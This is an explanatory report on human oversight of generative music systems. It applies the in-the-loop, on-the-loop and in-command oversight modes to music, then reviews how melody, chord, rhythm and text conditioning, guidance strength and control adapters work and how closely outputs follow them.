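# Human oversight of generative music systems: in the loop, on the loop and in command

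## The three oversight modes and what they mean for music

Human oversight of a generative music system covers the ways people can monitor, steer, correct, stop or decline to use it. Some systems continue a melody or add chords to a tune, while others produce a finished recording, including vocals, from a one-sentence description. The level of human involvement also varies widely. A composer may accept or reject every bar, while a hotel may leave a system playing in the lobby all day with nobody paying attention.

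European AI ethics has three names for these distances. A human can be in the loop (abbreviated HITL), on the loop (HOTL) or in command (HIC). The usual definitions of these terms come from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). An independent High-Level Expert Group, appointed by the Commission in 2018, wrote the guidelines, received more than 500 comments on a first draft and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements is human agency and oversight. The others are robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The group wrote for AI in general, and others had to work out what its terms mean for a system that composes music.

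### What the expert group wrote

Under the group's definition, a person is in the loop if they can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. A person on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it once it runs. A person in command can oversee everything the system does, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in a particular situation. They may decide not to use the system, set how much discretion people keep while using it, or ensure that someone can override its output.

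Other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The three modes are therefore not a ranking with human-in-the-loop at the top. A firm that sells hotels a system for unattended background music breaks no rule by not having a person review each bar of music, but it needs to test the system more beforehand than a firm whose users hear and approve everything they keep.

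All three definitions concern what a person is able to do, so a songwriter who could reject any phrase but always accepts the first one still meets the definition of being in the loop. The definitions don't rule out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The group also did not define "decision cycle". The meaning is fairly clear for a bank's credit system, where one application leads to one decision. A song has no such natural unit, which causes much of the difficulty in applying these terms to music.

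In July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 participants, the group turned its requirements into a checklist, the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Developers and deployers fill it in themselves, so a music company's answers about oversight are self-reported.

### Where the terms came from

"In the loop" began as an engineering term, not an ethical one. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched digitised publications and found the earliest clear use in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, though engineers had probably been saying it since the 1940s. The context was missile fire control, where a human operator was part of a control loop along with mechanical and electrical components. Birmingham and Taylor noted in 1954 that a designer can count on the operator to adapt and make the best of a bad control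 system. But this adaptability also makes the operator hard to model, because an equation that describes a person in one loop fails in another. Birmingham and Taylor wanted to keep the operator's task as simple as possible, ideally no more complex than an amplifier's.

So the person in the loop was a component that Birmingham hoped to replace with machinery wherever feasible. Watching over the machine for safety was a separate job. It is a little strange that "in the loop" now means the closest form of human control.

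Other fields borrowed the term. Anderson and Fort list ten meanings, including a trainee inside a military simulation and, from 1993, a person who helps to train a machine-learning algorithm. The machine-learning sense is still common, but it is misleading in music. A listener paid to rate thousands of clips is in the loop in that sense, but has no say over any song the finished system produces.

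"On the loop" is a newer phrase than "in the loop". The earliest use Anderson and Fort found, from 2000, concerns touch devices for exploring virtual museum objects. About a decade later, the phrase was associated with drones. US Air Force planners predicted in 2009 that people would increasingly move from in the loop to on the loop, where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions.

The campaign against autonomous weapons then defined these terms clearly. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and attacks under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matches the on-the-loop category to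 what a US directive called "human-supervised" weapons. But the organisation classed a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the weapon was in effect out of the loop. By the same test, a hotel employee who is nominally responsible for the lobby music but never hears it is not overseeing it.

Human Rights Watch considers a person to be on the loop if they can override a weapon while it is running. The European expert group instead asked the person on the loop to monitor, and mentioned overriding only in its description of the in-command mode.

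"In command" is the newest of the three, but older than Anderson and Fort supposed. They credited it to the 2019 guidelines and, in a footnote, linked a few online traces from 2017 to the development of the expert group. That group did not yet exist in 2017, but on 31 May of that year the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other organised interests, adopted an opinion on its own initiative, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The vote was 159 to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish edition of the EU's Official Journal (*Sztuczna inteligencja*, 2017).

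Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion as rapporteur, called for a "human-in-command approach" in the accompanying EESC press release, *Artificial Intelligence*. She meant that people should keep technical control of AI and also decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which tasks to hand over to it.

The Commission announced its plan for an expert group the following March, and Muller said the plan fully took on board the committee's requests, according to EU Reporter. In January 2019 the EESC (2019) was still asking for a human-in-command approach. The phrase appeared in the guidelines three months later. Muller had joined the expert group by then, so the group very likely took the phrase directly from the committee.

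Muller's "we" was society at large, choosing which work to give to machines. The expert group still considered the wider effects but shifted the decision to "any particular situation", which could be one producer's choice about one song. Music raises both kinds of question. Whether broadcasters should fill their programmes with generated music is a question for society, but whether to use a generated drum track on a particular song is mainly for its producer to decide.

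### The modes in a framework for music

In March 2025, de Berardinis, Porcaro and colleagues published *Towards Responsible AI Music*, which translates the guidelines into detailed musical terms by deriving 45 "responsible features" from the seven requirements. They drew on earlier literature, interviews with musicians and ethics experts, and principles published by industry groups. They call the list version 1.0 and still want musicians, developers, lawyers and others to rank its items. The list is a proposal, with no measurements of whether a system with these features leaves people in better control.

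Four of the 45 features concern oversight. In creative feedback, the user repeatedly responds to the system's output and the system revises it. Conditioning means giving the model an input, such as a melody, chords or text, for its output to follow. De Berardinis and colleagues place both in the loop. Artist involvement means that creative professionals take part in the design or report on their experiences of using the system, and the paper places it on the loop. The fourth feature is a "red button" that halts generation, and it belongs to no particular mode.

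Their definition of in the loop repeats the expert group's. Creative feedback fits it well, but conditioning fits less easily. If a composer supplies an eight-bar melody and the system harmonises the whole passage, she has intervened once, beforehand. She was in the loop if the decision cycle is the whole passage, but not if each chord is a decision cycle. The researchers may have noticed some of this, since they label only creative feedback as HITL in their summary table.

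Their account of on the loop departs further from its source. They write that HOTL "relies on human feedback to improve its performance over time". The expert group did not mention performance, and it included monitoring, which this definition omits. Suppose a developer consults twenty composers during design and then ships a system that plays unattended in public. This counts as on the loop under the musical definition but meets only half of the 2019 definition, because nobody monitors the system while it runs.

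De Berardinis and colleagues do address monitoring. They want musicians, ethics experts and engineers to assess a system's outputs continuously, and they suggest that a system that runs into problems could mute itself and alert a human operator. But they list these ideas under fairness and robustness, so a developer who read only the oversight features would miss them.

De Berardinis and colleagues give human-in-command (HIC) the least attention of the three modes. They define it as the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, which leaves out the power to decide when and how to use the system, and they label none of the 45 features HIC. They come closest to discussing command under accountability, where they argue that developers who can find no ethical trade-off between conflicting requirements should reconsider developing or using the model, and that the decision-makers should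 answer for the effects. They give no musical example, but a composer who keeps AI out of a commission is exercising command, and so is a record label that allows generated music in demos but not in releases.

### Conflicting definitions

Writers outside music have also changed what the terms mean. *Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from the research centre Know-Center and the testing company SGS, orders the modes by degree of automation. The least automated is "human autonomy", also called human-in-command, in which a person takes an active part in every decision and has a very high task load. The paper's examples of this mode are a calculator and a translation app. Next is in the loop, in which a person is involved in an essential part of the decisions, followed by on the loop, in which a person monitors passively and has a low task load.

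A songwriter who approves every chord is in command on this scale, but in the loop under the 2019 guidelines. A label manager who has never used the software but has banned it from the studio holds the clearest kind of command under the guidelines, yet has no place on the scale. The white paper is also inconsistent, because a page later its definition of human-in-command includes supervising the system's operation and "deployment status", which is much closer to the European sense.

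| Source | In the loop | On the loop | In command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, on weapons | The weapon uses force only on a human command | An operator can override the weapon | No such category |
| European Commission, on AI generally | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | A person can intervene in design and monitors operation | A person oversees all activity and effects, and decides when and how to use the system |
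| Kopeinik and colleagues, on AI generally | A person takes part in an essential share of decisions | A person monitors and steps in when the machine fails or seems likely to | A person takes part in every decision; also, a person supervises operation and deployment |
| de Berardinis and colleagues, on music | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | Human feedback improves performance over time | A person can oversee overall activity |

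Kopeinik and colleagues admit that the terminology is vague and that its various meanings usually conflict. They cite Anderson and Fort, who argue that the terms combine two incompatible views of the human, as part of the machine and as its overseer, and that repairing them for ethical use would be unwieldy. Anderson and Fort propose a new scale that rates how far people participate in the communities that produce a technology.

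They have a point about the two pictures, as the paid rater of clips shows, but their reading of the 2019 definitions is less convincing. They treat the modes as layers, each adding powers to the one before. The person in the loop can steer, the person on the loop can also watch, and the person in command can also switch the system off and decide whether anyone builds it at all. In music, these powers are separate, and different people tend to hold them. The label manager can refuse the software without being able to steer any of its notes, while the songwriter can steer every phrase on a service whose launch she could not prevent.

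### Models, systems, notes and sound

What the person oversees also matters. De Berardinis and colleagues distinguish the music model from the generative music system. A music model is the algorithm that generates, completes or alters music. Its rules may be explicit, such as logical statements about harmony, or learned from data, such as a probability distribution over the next note. A generative music system is everything people build around a model so that others can use it: the interface, the settings it exposes or hides, the handling of data, the filters and the terms of use.

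The same model can be used in many systems, and a person's opportunities to intervene depend on the system. MusicVAE, a model from Google, has been used in browser toys such as Beat Blender and Melody Mixer and in Magenta Studio, a plug-in for the production program Ableton Live. A model that predicts one note at a time could in principle pause after every note for approval. If the same model is placed behind a text box and a "generate" button, the user hears nothing until the piece is finished. A claim that a model keeps a human in the loop is therefore incomplete without a description of the system around it.

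The terms of use also matter. De Berardinis and colleagues report that AIVA, a composition service, assigned copyright to users only on its premium plans and otherwise kept it. A user on the free plan might have chosen and revised every phrase of a piece without having the right to decide on its release.

Machine-learning engineers or mathematicians usually make the model, while interface designers, software developers and data engineers make the system. A composer who advises on the interface is on the loop for the system, in the design part of that role, but may have had no influence on which recordings the model was trained on.

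The form of the output also affects how small a decision a person can sensibly make. Symbolic generation produces notes as data, for example in the MIDI format, which records which note sounds, when and how loudly. Audio generation produces the sound itself. A person can read a symbolic result, see that the bass plays an F where the chord has an F sharp, and change that one note. In an audio result, the bass, the voice and the room may all be mixed into one waveform, with no separate F to correct. The user can regenerate the passage or process the sound, but both are less precise. Some systems generate notes first and then render them as audio, or produce separate audio tracks, so a product that outputs audio may still allow finer corrections.

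### One song, several decision cycles

A songwriter asks an audio system for a three-minute song at 120 beats a minute. How many decisions does the system make, and how many of them could she intervene in?

At the finest level, an audio model may take thousands of steps to generate a song. Meta's MusicGen works in frames of a fiftieth of a second, so three minutes of music takes 9,000 frames. A frame is too short for anyone to hear whether it belongs in a chorus. Audio diffusion systems, which start from noise and refine a whole clip over many passes, don't even generate the song in order. Nobody is in the loop at this level. A symbolic system could keep the user in the loop by suggesting one melody note at a time and waiting for a response, though this would take patience.

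Reviewing the music phrase by phrase is more manageable. Three minutes at this tempo is 360 beats, or 90 bars of four beats, which makes about 22 four-bar phrases of eight seconds each. If the system paused after each phrase, she could accept, change or reject it. Many systems offer something similar after the music is generated through infilling, which regenerates a chosen part while the rest stays fixed. She can then change any phrase without having to approve every one.

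If the system returns only complete songs, each of her decision cycles covers one candidate, meaning one generated output that she can judge. She listens to two, dislikes both, rewrites her description and keeps the third. She has been in the loop for every candidate, but not for the individual phrases within them. Conditioning clearly counts as in-the-loop control at the candidate level, because each new input comes between one full result and the next.

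The release decision is then a separate cycle, and the person in that loop may be a manager at her label who has never opened the software. He can accept the recording, send it back or drop it. She may have no vote on the release, and he may not know that she rejected two earlier candidates or that she never looked closely at the second verse.

Suppose a company generates 1,000 three-minute songs a week for background playlists. Listening to each one once would take 50 hours, more than one employee's normal working week, not counting time spent rejecting or fixing songs. The company could hire more listeners to stay in the loop for every song, but it will more likely check a sample and watch for complaints, which puts its staff on the loop. The executive who decides whether the playlists should include generated music at all is in command, even if they never hear any of it.

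A single song can have a human in the loop, on the loop, in command and out of the loop at once. The claim "This system keeps a human in the loop" doesn't specify which cycle or which human it means. A company could truthfully make that claim because a user can press "try again", because a manager signs off each release or because paid listeners once rated the training clips. These three arrangements differ greatly in what they offer a composer who cares about the voice leading in bar 12.

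### The definitions from here on

The 2019 definitions are still the most useful because they separate powers that different people hold, but for music they need to specify which decision cycle and which person they refer to. A decision cycle is one round in which the system produces something a person could accept, change or reject. This output may be a note, a phrase, a whole song or a release, but not an audio frame, because no one could judge it.

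In this report, a person is in the loop if they can intervene in every decision cycle of a stated kind. A person is on the loop if they can intervene while the system is designed and they monitor it while it runs. Someone who does only one of these, such as a composer who advises a developer but doesn't monitor the system, fills half of the role. A person is in command if they oversee the system's whole activity and its effects and can decide when and how to use it, or not to use it. A paid rater who supplies judgements but can neither change nor stop a result is a source of training data and has none of these three roles, unless the job includes some say over the system.

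Human Rights Watch and the expert group assign the power to override to different oversight modes. The stop control, which halts generation at once, belongs with monitoring, on the loop, because it is useful only if somebody is listening. Whoever is in command is responsible for the rule that a system may not run without one.

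## Steering a system with melody, harmony, rhythm and text

A musician who wants a particular tune from a generative system has to supply it in a form that the music model can use. In this process, called conditioning, the musician provides an input, such as a hummed melody, a chord chart or a sentence. Software encodes the input as numbers, and the model uses them as it generates music that should follow them. The musician can lose control if the encoding drops something she cared about, and the model may follow only part of what remains.

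### Encoding a melody

A chromagram is a grid with 12 rows, one for each pitch class from C to B, and a column for each short slice of time. Each cell records how strongly that pitch class sounds in that slice, with all octaves added together. Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023) used chromagrams to control melody in Meta's MusicGen, as they describe in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*. When they used the whole grid in early experiments, the model often reproduced the source recording instead of making something new around its tune, so they kept only the strongest pitch class in each slice.

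One pitch class per slice is enough to specify a tune, but it leaves out the octave and the voicing. If a singer leaps from middle C to the C above, the encoding shows one long C. If a pianist plays a loud E over a C major chord, the encoding keeps only the E, and the model may put a different chord under it. Timing is also coarser, because MusicGen's software measures each slice over about half a second of sound. That is a full beat at 120 beats a minute, so a fast run blurs together. Copet and colleagues chose the long window to keep the model from recovering fine detail of the original.

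*Music ControlNet* (Wu, Donahue and colleagues, 2023) used the same encoding with finer time slices, about 86 a second, and filtered out sound below middle C because a loud bass line would otherwise often supply the strongest pitch class. The filter suits a violinist better than a cellist whose tune lies mostly below middle C. The musician doesn't have to write notation in either system. She can hum the tune, play it on a piano or, with Music ControlNet, draw its contour.

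### Encoding chords, beats, recordings and words

*MusicGen-Chord* (2024) describes a simple way to give MusicGen chords through its melody input, by switching on several pitch classes at once, such as C, E and G for a C major chord. The model needs no further training. The user can enter the root and type of each chord or upload a recording, from which other software estimates the chords.

A set of pitch classes is still ambiguous. C6 and A minor 7 contain the same four notes, and a C major chord with E in the bass looks the same as one with C in the bass. *ViTex* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2026), a system for multi-instrument symbolic music, avoids this by recording the root and the bass note separately for every beat. *Chord-conditioned Melody and Bass Generation* (Salem, Shokri and Devaney, 2025) instead reduces all harmony to 24 symbols, one major and one minor chord for each of the 12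 notes, and drops inversions. That is a reasonable simplification for an experiment on Mozart and Beethoven, but it gives a composer no way to request a particular bass note under a chord.

For rhythm, Wu and colleagues ran a beat detector over recordings and used its output as the control. The detector estimates how likely each slice is to fall on a beat and how likely it is to fall on a downbeat, the first beat of a bar. These probabilities form curves over time, which a film composer could shift so that a downbeat lands on a cut. Drawing the curves by hand gave the researchers poorer results, so their musician borrows a rhythm from an existing song and stretches it to the new tempo. Loudness is easier to control, because she can draw it as a line that rises and falls over time.

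A recording can also control the system, but it may carry more than the musician wants to pass on. A vocal track contains the tune, the phrasing, the words and the singer's voice. JASCO, a 2024 system that accepts chords, melodies and drum tracks, narrows each input and blurs it in time so that mainly the relevant information gets through. In *DiffSynth-Music* (September 2026), Duan, Gao and colleagues process the recording itself, replacing the voice with a plain tone that keeps its pitch and loudness but loses most of the words and timbre. They warn that traces of both may remain.

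DiffSynth-Music takes all its controls as audio, and this "prosody" track is one of five. The others are a click track for the beats, the separated vocals, the separated accompaniment, and a ten-second excerpt that sets the style but not the timing.

Text is the easiest input to supply and the least exact. MusicGen passes the description through a language encoder, and the model uses the encoded text at every step of generation. Text works well for describing qualities of the whole piece, such as genre or mood. Wu and colleagues note that it takes a full sentence to describe just the first note of a score, including its tempo, length, pitch, loudness and instrument. Such exact descriptions are rare in training data, which may be another reason models follow them badly.

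### How guidance strengthens a condition

Supplying a condition doesn't guarantee that the output will follow it. The usual way to strengthen its effect is classifier-free guidance. During training, developers blank out the condition some of the time (20% of the time for MusicGen), so that one model learns to generate both with and without it. When a user generates music, the software runs the model both ways and exaggerates the difference:

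guided score = u + g(c − u)

Here u is the score of a possible next note without the condition, c is its score with the condition, and g is the guidance strength. At g = 0 the condition has no effect. At g = 1 the formula returns c, and above 1 it moves the score past c, further from u.

Suppose the supplied melody calls for an E, and the model's two candidates for the next note are E and F. Without the melody, E scores 1 and F scores 1.5. With the melody, E scores 2 and F scores 1. At g = 3, the guided scores are:

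- E: 1 + 3(2 − 1) = 4
- F: 1.5 + 3(1 − 1.5) = 0

The software turns two scores into odds by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of their difference. A difference of 4 gives odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of E. At g = 1, the melody would have given odds of only 2.7 to 1, and without the melody F would have been more likely than E. Guidance has made the mild preference for E a strong one, but F still comes up about once in 56 choices, so a tune with 100 notes like this one would contain about two wrong notes.

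MusicGen uses g = 3, although its outputs are short codes for slices of sound, not named notes. Diffusion systems apply the same formula to their estimate of how to refine the clip, and Duan and colleagues set g to 4. Wu and colleagues also use 4, but only for genre and mood, so the formula doesn't strengthen their melody, loudness and rhythm controls.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes guidance as a trade of diversity for adherence. A songwriter who asks for ten candidates at a high guidance setting should expect them to resemble one another more than they would at a lower one.

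With two conditions, one setting may not be enough. ViTex takes a chord progression and a picture of the instrumental texture, which shows which instruments play, when and how high. Yi and colleagues give each condition its own strength:

guided score = u + a(t − u) + b(h − u) + ab(j − t − h + u)

In this version, t is the score with the texture alone, h is the score with the chords alone, and j is the score with both. The two strengths are a and b. If both are 1, the formula reduces to j, the model's ordinary prediction from both inputs. If b is 0, the chords drop out and the formula becomes the one for simple guidance. A composer could make the system follow the chords closely and the texture loosely, but each step needs four runs of the model, compared with two for simple guidance.

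She can do this only if the interface exposes the settings. Copet and colleagues list the lack of fine control over adherence as a limitation of MusicGen, which relies mostly on the single value g. If a developer fixes g and puts the model behind a text box, the developer decides how closely the music follows every user's melody, and a user who wants the bridge to follow it more loosely can't change the setting.

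### What it costs to add a control

Developers can build a control into a model during its initial training, as Copet and colleagues did with melody in MusicGen. They trained it on 20,000 hours of licensed music and used 64 graphics processors for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Few music companies would repeat that training to add a chord input, so most later work adds controls to a model that has already been trained.

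Fine-tuning continues the training of the model itself. *MusiConGen* (2024) adds rhythm and chord control to MusicGen this way, using about 250 hours of music according to Modrzejewski and colleagues. New training can damage what the model already does well. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PopMelodyGen*, measured this in a symbolic melody generator. After initial training on 100,000 melodies written by a rule-based program, its phrases ended on a suitable note at a rate of 0.893. Fine-tuning on real pop songs alone lowered the rate to 0.320, but with one rule-made melody mixed in for every two real ones, the rate was 0.834. They were teaching the model a style rather than a new control, but any fine-tuning carries the same risk.

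Developers usually add a control branch by freezing the original model and training a partial copy of it alongside. Wu and colleagues copied half of their network, fed the melody, loudness and rhythm into the copy, and added its output to the main network. The connecting layers start at zero, so the branch changes nothing at first, and its influence grows during training. Training the base model took 32 processors five days. Adding all three controls took eight processors three days, or 15% of the processor time.

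An adapter also works with a frozen model, but the part that developers train is usually much smaller. Coco-Mulla, from 2023, adds chord and drum control to a frozen MusicGen, and Modrzejewski and colleagues report that it used just 17 hours of training data. The developer trains only the adapter and can remove it later to get the original model back unchanged.

DiffSynth-Music also keeps its generator frozen, but its three adapters are large. Each has the same design as the generator and starts from the generator's weights. Duan and colleagues trained them on controls extracted from about 60,000 recordings. When someone uses the system, an adapter turns a control into a set of entries that the generator uses alongside its own. The control doesn't change during a run, so the system saves computation by running the adapter once and reusing the entries at all 50 refinement steps.

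| Route | What developers train | Example | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in from the start | The whole model | MusicGen, 2023 | 20,000 hours of music |
| Fine-tuning | The existing model | MusiConGen, 2024 | 250 hours |
| Control branch | A partial copy of the model | Music ControlNet, 2023 | 24 processor-days, after 160 for the base model |
| Small adapter | An added module | Coco-Mulla, 2023 | 17 hours |
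| Large adapter | Three full-design modules | DiffSynth-Music, 2026 | About 60,000 recordings |
| New encoding only | Nothing | MusicGen-Chord, 2024 | None |

The figures show how the routes differ in the resources they need, but not which gives the best control for those resources. Modrzejewski and colleagues found that nobody had compared the routes under one protocol. Using fewer resources doesn't have to mean worse control. *MuseControlLite* (2025) reports higher melody accuracy than both MusicGen's melody version and a control branch for Stable Audio Open, with fewer trained parameters. It matched the text slightly less well than the control branch did, possibly because its training music came from a single collection.

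### How closely the output follows

Researchers usually measure control adherence by extracting the controlled feature from the output and comparing it with the input. Melody accuracy is the share of time slices in which the output has the right pitch class. Beat F1 combines the share of generated beats that match a requested beat with the share of requested beats that the system produced. A perfect score is 1. Wu and colleagues count two beats as matching if they are less than 70 milliseconds apart.

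| System and control | Measure | Without the control | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, melody | Similarity of chromagrams | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Music ControlNet, melody | Melody accuracy | 8.5% | 58.3% |
| Music ControlNet, rhythm | Beat F1 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| DiffSynth-Music, beats | Beat F1 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| DiffSynth-Music, prosody | Share of sung slices within half a semitone | 0.04 | 0.47 |

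All of these controls have a large effect. Without a melody, Music ControlNet scores 8.5%, about the one-in-twelve rate that random guessing would give, so nearly all of the 58.3% comes from the control. Wu and colleagues also report that their system was 49% more faithful to supplied melodies than MusicGen, although their model is one thirty-fifth the size.

Those scores come from controls that the researchers extracted from finished recordings. Wu and colleagues also tested inputs closer to what a musician would supply, including their own piano recordings of ten classical tunes. Melody accuracy rose to 78.2%, and beat F1 rose to 0.89 with rhythms stretched to new tempos. A single piano line is simpler than a melody taken from a full mix, which probably explains the improvement. This is encouraging for a songwriter at a keyboard, but more than a fifth of the slices still had the wrong pitch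 class. Downbeat F1 was only 0.45, so the output usually kept the beat but often misplaced the start of the bar.

The prosody test for DiffSynth-Music is stricter, because a note in the wrong octave counts as wrong. The singing matched the requested pitch less than half of the time, so a composer would still need to check any vocal line the system produced.

Listeners also hear a smaller difference than the automatic measure indicates. Copet and colleagues asked people to rate, out of 100, how well a generated clip matched the melody of a reference. Clips made from text alone scored 64, and clips made with the melody scored 73. The automatic similarity score rose from 0.10 to 0.66. The raters may have been generous to the text-only clips, or they may have mistaken a shared style for a shared tune.

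Measures of harmony have a different problem, which is that real composers don't always follow the rules. Salem and colleagues compared generated lines with held-out music by Mozart and Beethoven, using a ratio that rises as more notes belong to the current chord. The real melodies scored 0.66 and the real bass lines 0.61. Their best model, which wrote the bass before the melody, scored slightly higher, at 0.72 for melody and 0.68 for bass, though the difference was not statistically significant.

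PopMelodyGen shows the same pattern in pop. Its harmony rate measures both whether notes in strong positions belong to the chord and whether notes in weak positions belong to the scale. Its cadence rate measures whether phrases end on a suitable note. Each version of the system generated 4,320 melodies, and 30 people also rated a sample of 18 songs.

| Version | Harmony rate | Cadence rate | Listener rating out of 5 | Chosen as best of three |
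|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.23 | 25.6% |
| Model trained on the program's melodies | 0.998 | 0.893 | 3.24 | 26.1% |
| Same model, adapted to real pop | 0.983 | 0.834 | 3.55 | 48.3% |
| Real pop songs | 0.898 | 0.798 | not rated | not rated |

People most liked the version that followed the rules least strictly. That version had also learned from real songs, and the others had not, so the result doesn't prove that looser control improves a melody. But perfect adherence clearly isn't a sensible target by itself, because the rule-based program had a perfect score on both measures and the lowest rating.

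### Whether control lowers the quality

There is only weak evidence that tighter control makes the music sound worse, even though it gives the model less freedom. Copet and colleagues found that a melody input worsened MusicGen's Fréchet Audio Distance from 3.4 to 5.0. This metric compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real recordings, and lower is better. Human ratings of quality hardly changed (80.7 without the melody, 81.3 with it). In Music ControlNet, the same distance improved from 1.51 to 1.14 when the researchers applied all three extracted controls. Duan and colleagues report automatic production-quality scores between 8.06 and 8.24 across their five controls, compared with 8.10 for the unmodified generator.

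Controls more consistently reduce how well the music matches its text description. In DiffSynth-Music, the score for this match fell with every control, from 0.40 to between 0.35 and 0.39. In Music ControlNet, it fell from 0.28 to 0.25 with all three controls on. *MusiConGen* similarly concludes from a user study that there is room to improve rhythm and chord control while keeping the music relevant to the text. A producer who asks for "dreamy synth-pop" and also supplies a strict drum pattern may get music that follows the pattern but sounds somewhat less dreamy.

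A clearer drawback is that the results were more often dull when Wu and colleagues supplied simple melodies and loudness curves of their own. The system might play the tune on one instrument over a single unchanging chord, or match a loudness curve with a monotonous bass. The Fréchet distance also rose, from 1.34 to 1.81 for melody. The system therefore followed simple inputs most accurately but developed them least, and these are the inputs a musician is most likely to supply.

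There is some reason to doubt these quality scores. Kader and Karmaker (2025), in *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation*, conclude that automatic measures correlate poorly with human perception and lack common standards. The CLAP score, a common measure of how well the music matches the text, relies on a model that was not designed specifically for music. The Fréchet distance depends on the software and reference recordings used to compute it, so a 1.5 in one paper can't be compared with a 3.4 in another. Duan and colleagues have not yet run a listening test, and they evaluated each control separately, although people will want to combine them.

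### Controls that affect each other

Wu and colleagues treat melody, loudness and rhythm as separate inputs, but their results show that the three are linked. When the model received only a rhythm, the correlation between its output's loudness and the target loudness, which it was not given, rose from about zero to 0.26. When it received only a melody, beat F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.40. The researchers suggest that rhythm and loudness are naturally correlated. In most recorded music, louder passages also tend to have more instruments and busier drums.

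A control can therefore change things the musician didn't ask to change. She draws a rising line to make the last chorus louder, and the system adds percussion. A human arranger would often have done the same, but if she wanted the same sparse arrangement played harder, she has no input for that. The vocal control in DiffSynth-Music has the same problem, because it can carry the singer's identity and words along with the tune. The separate prosody track is an attempt to disentangle them.

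### Words that need interpreting

Studio language is much vaguer than any of these inputs. *The Interpretation Gap in Text-to-Music Generation Models* (Zang and Zhang, 2024) divides musical communication into three stages: expressing an intention, interpreting it and carrying it out. When a producer asks for "more feelings", for example, an experienced singer varies the loudness and articulation, while a novice moves closer to the microphone. Both carry out what they understood competently, but only the experienced singer has interpreted the request well.

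They quote a producer working with Billie Eilish who asks for a chorus that is quieter, "or softer, or, babier", and sings to demonstrate. A chromagram could encode the demonstration, but not what made it "babier". They argue that most systems accept either broad descriptions or exact signals such as chords, and very little in between, where musicians mostly communicate. Text-to-music models respond mainly to keywords and fail on negation and the order of events. That would make "no drums until the second verse" a risky prompt, because "drums" is its most prominent keyword.

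Zang and Zhang report no experiment of their own, and their review of systems dates from 2024. They propose training models on examples of human interpretation, or placing a language model with more musical knowledge between the musician and the generator. Since then, developers have built systems that turn a request into a readable plan of sections and instruments. Users can correct this plan before or after hearing the music.

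That approach makes sense because closer adherence to a prompt can't correct a misinterpretation of it. If software maps "spacious" to reverb, a stronger guidance setting only adds more reverb, whereas an experienced producer would also cut the low frequencies.

### Controls that fit some traditions badly

The 12 pitch classes of a chromagram match the keys of a piano, but much music uses pitches between them. An Arabic maqam may include a third about halfway between the major and minor third, which a chromagram has to assign to one or the other. Melody accuracy would not reflect this error, because it uses the same 12 classes and the wrong note would count as correct.

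Control over rhythm has similar limits. Yi and colleagues trained ViTex only on pieces in 4/4 at 110 to 130 beats a minute with no key changes. PopMelodyGen works only in 4/4 and excludes the two songs in its collection that use other meters. Its first stage of training covered 12 major keys and no minor ones. A beat-and-downbeat control can mark the start of a long rhythmic cycle in North Indian music, but it can't show which sections within the cycle are stressed.

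The training data adds to this. Copet and colleagues acknowledge that theirs contained a larger share of western-style music, and Kader and Karmaker list cross-cultural bias among the main faults of current evaluation methods. Both points are reasons to expect failures, but they don't show how often failures happen.

Some encodings look more promising, such as the prosody control in DiffSynth-Music, which follows a continuous pitch curve and so can represent a quarter tone or a slow slide as easily as a C sharp. But Duan and colleagues tested it on English and Mandarin songs, and they counted any pitch within half a semitone of the target as correct. A third sung between minor and major could therefore come out as either one and still count as correct.

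### Continuous control or a single instruction

Whether conditioning keeps a user in the loop depends on when the system accepts the next input. In PopMelodyGen, the user picks the whole chord progression before generation starts, so she gives one long instruction instead of controlling each bar as it is generated. The software then inserts a chord symbol at the start of every bar, before the model generates that bar's notes. With a different interface, the same model could pause at each bar line while she listened to the last bar and chose the next chord, which would put her in the loop for every bar.

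DiffSynth-Music would be harder to adapt because, like other diffusion systems, it finishes no bar until the run is over, so a person has nothing complete to judge partway through. Its saving in computation also depends on the control staying the same throughout the run. Some live systems accept new instructions between two-second chunks of music, but they generate music differently.

A musician who draws a loudness curve for every second of a piece specifies far more than one who types "sad piano", but both hand over their input and wait for the result. Music ControlNet also lets the musician specify part of a clip and leave the rest open. In one test, the researchers supplied a melody for between 1 and 4.5 seconds of a six-second clip, and the model followed it with 74% accuracy in that stretch. The model improvised the rest, and a musician has no say over that part until she hears it.

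The user is still in the loop from one candidate to the next, but how much this helps her depends on how closely the system follows the melody she supplies. If she hears a wrong note in the second phrase and supplies the melody again, the next candidate may correct that note but get a different one wrong. Wu and colleagues expect users to deal with dull results by generating a batch and picking the best. That may work well, but then her control comes as much from listening and choosing as from the melody she supplied.

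## Listening, choosing and revising during composition

Picking the best of a batch is the simplest form of creative feedback. In a fuller cycle, the system generates a few candidates, and the songwriter listens and chooses one. She then marks what she wants to change, such as the bass in bars 5 and 6, and the system regenerates that part. She listens again and repeats the process until she is satisfied or runs out of patience. The system's log would look much the same either way, so twelve rounds followed by "accept" don't prove that she got what she wanted.

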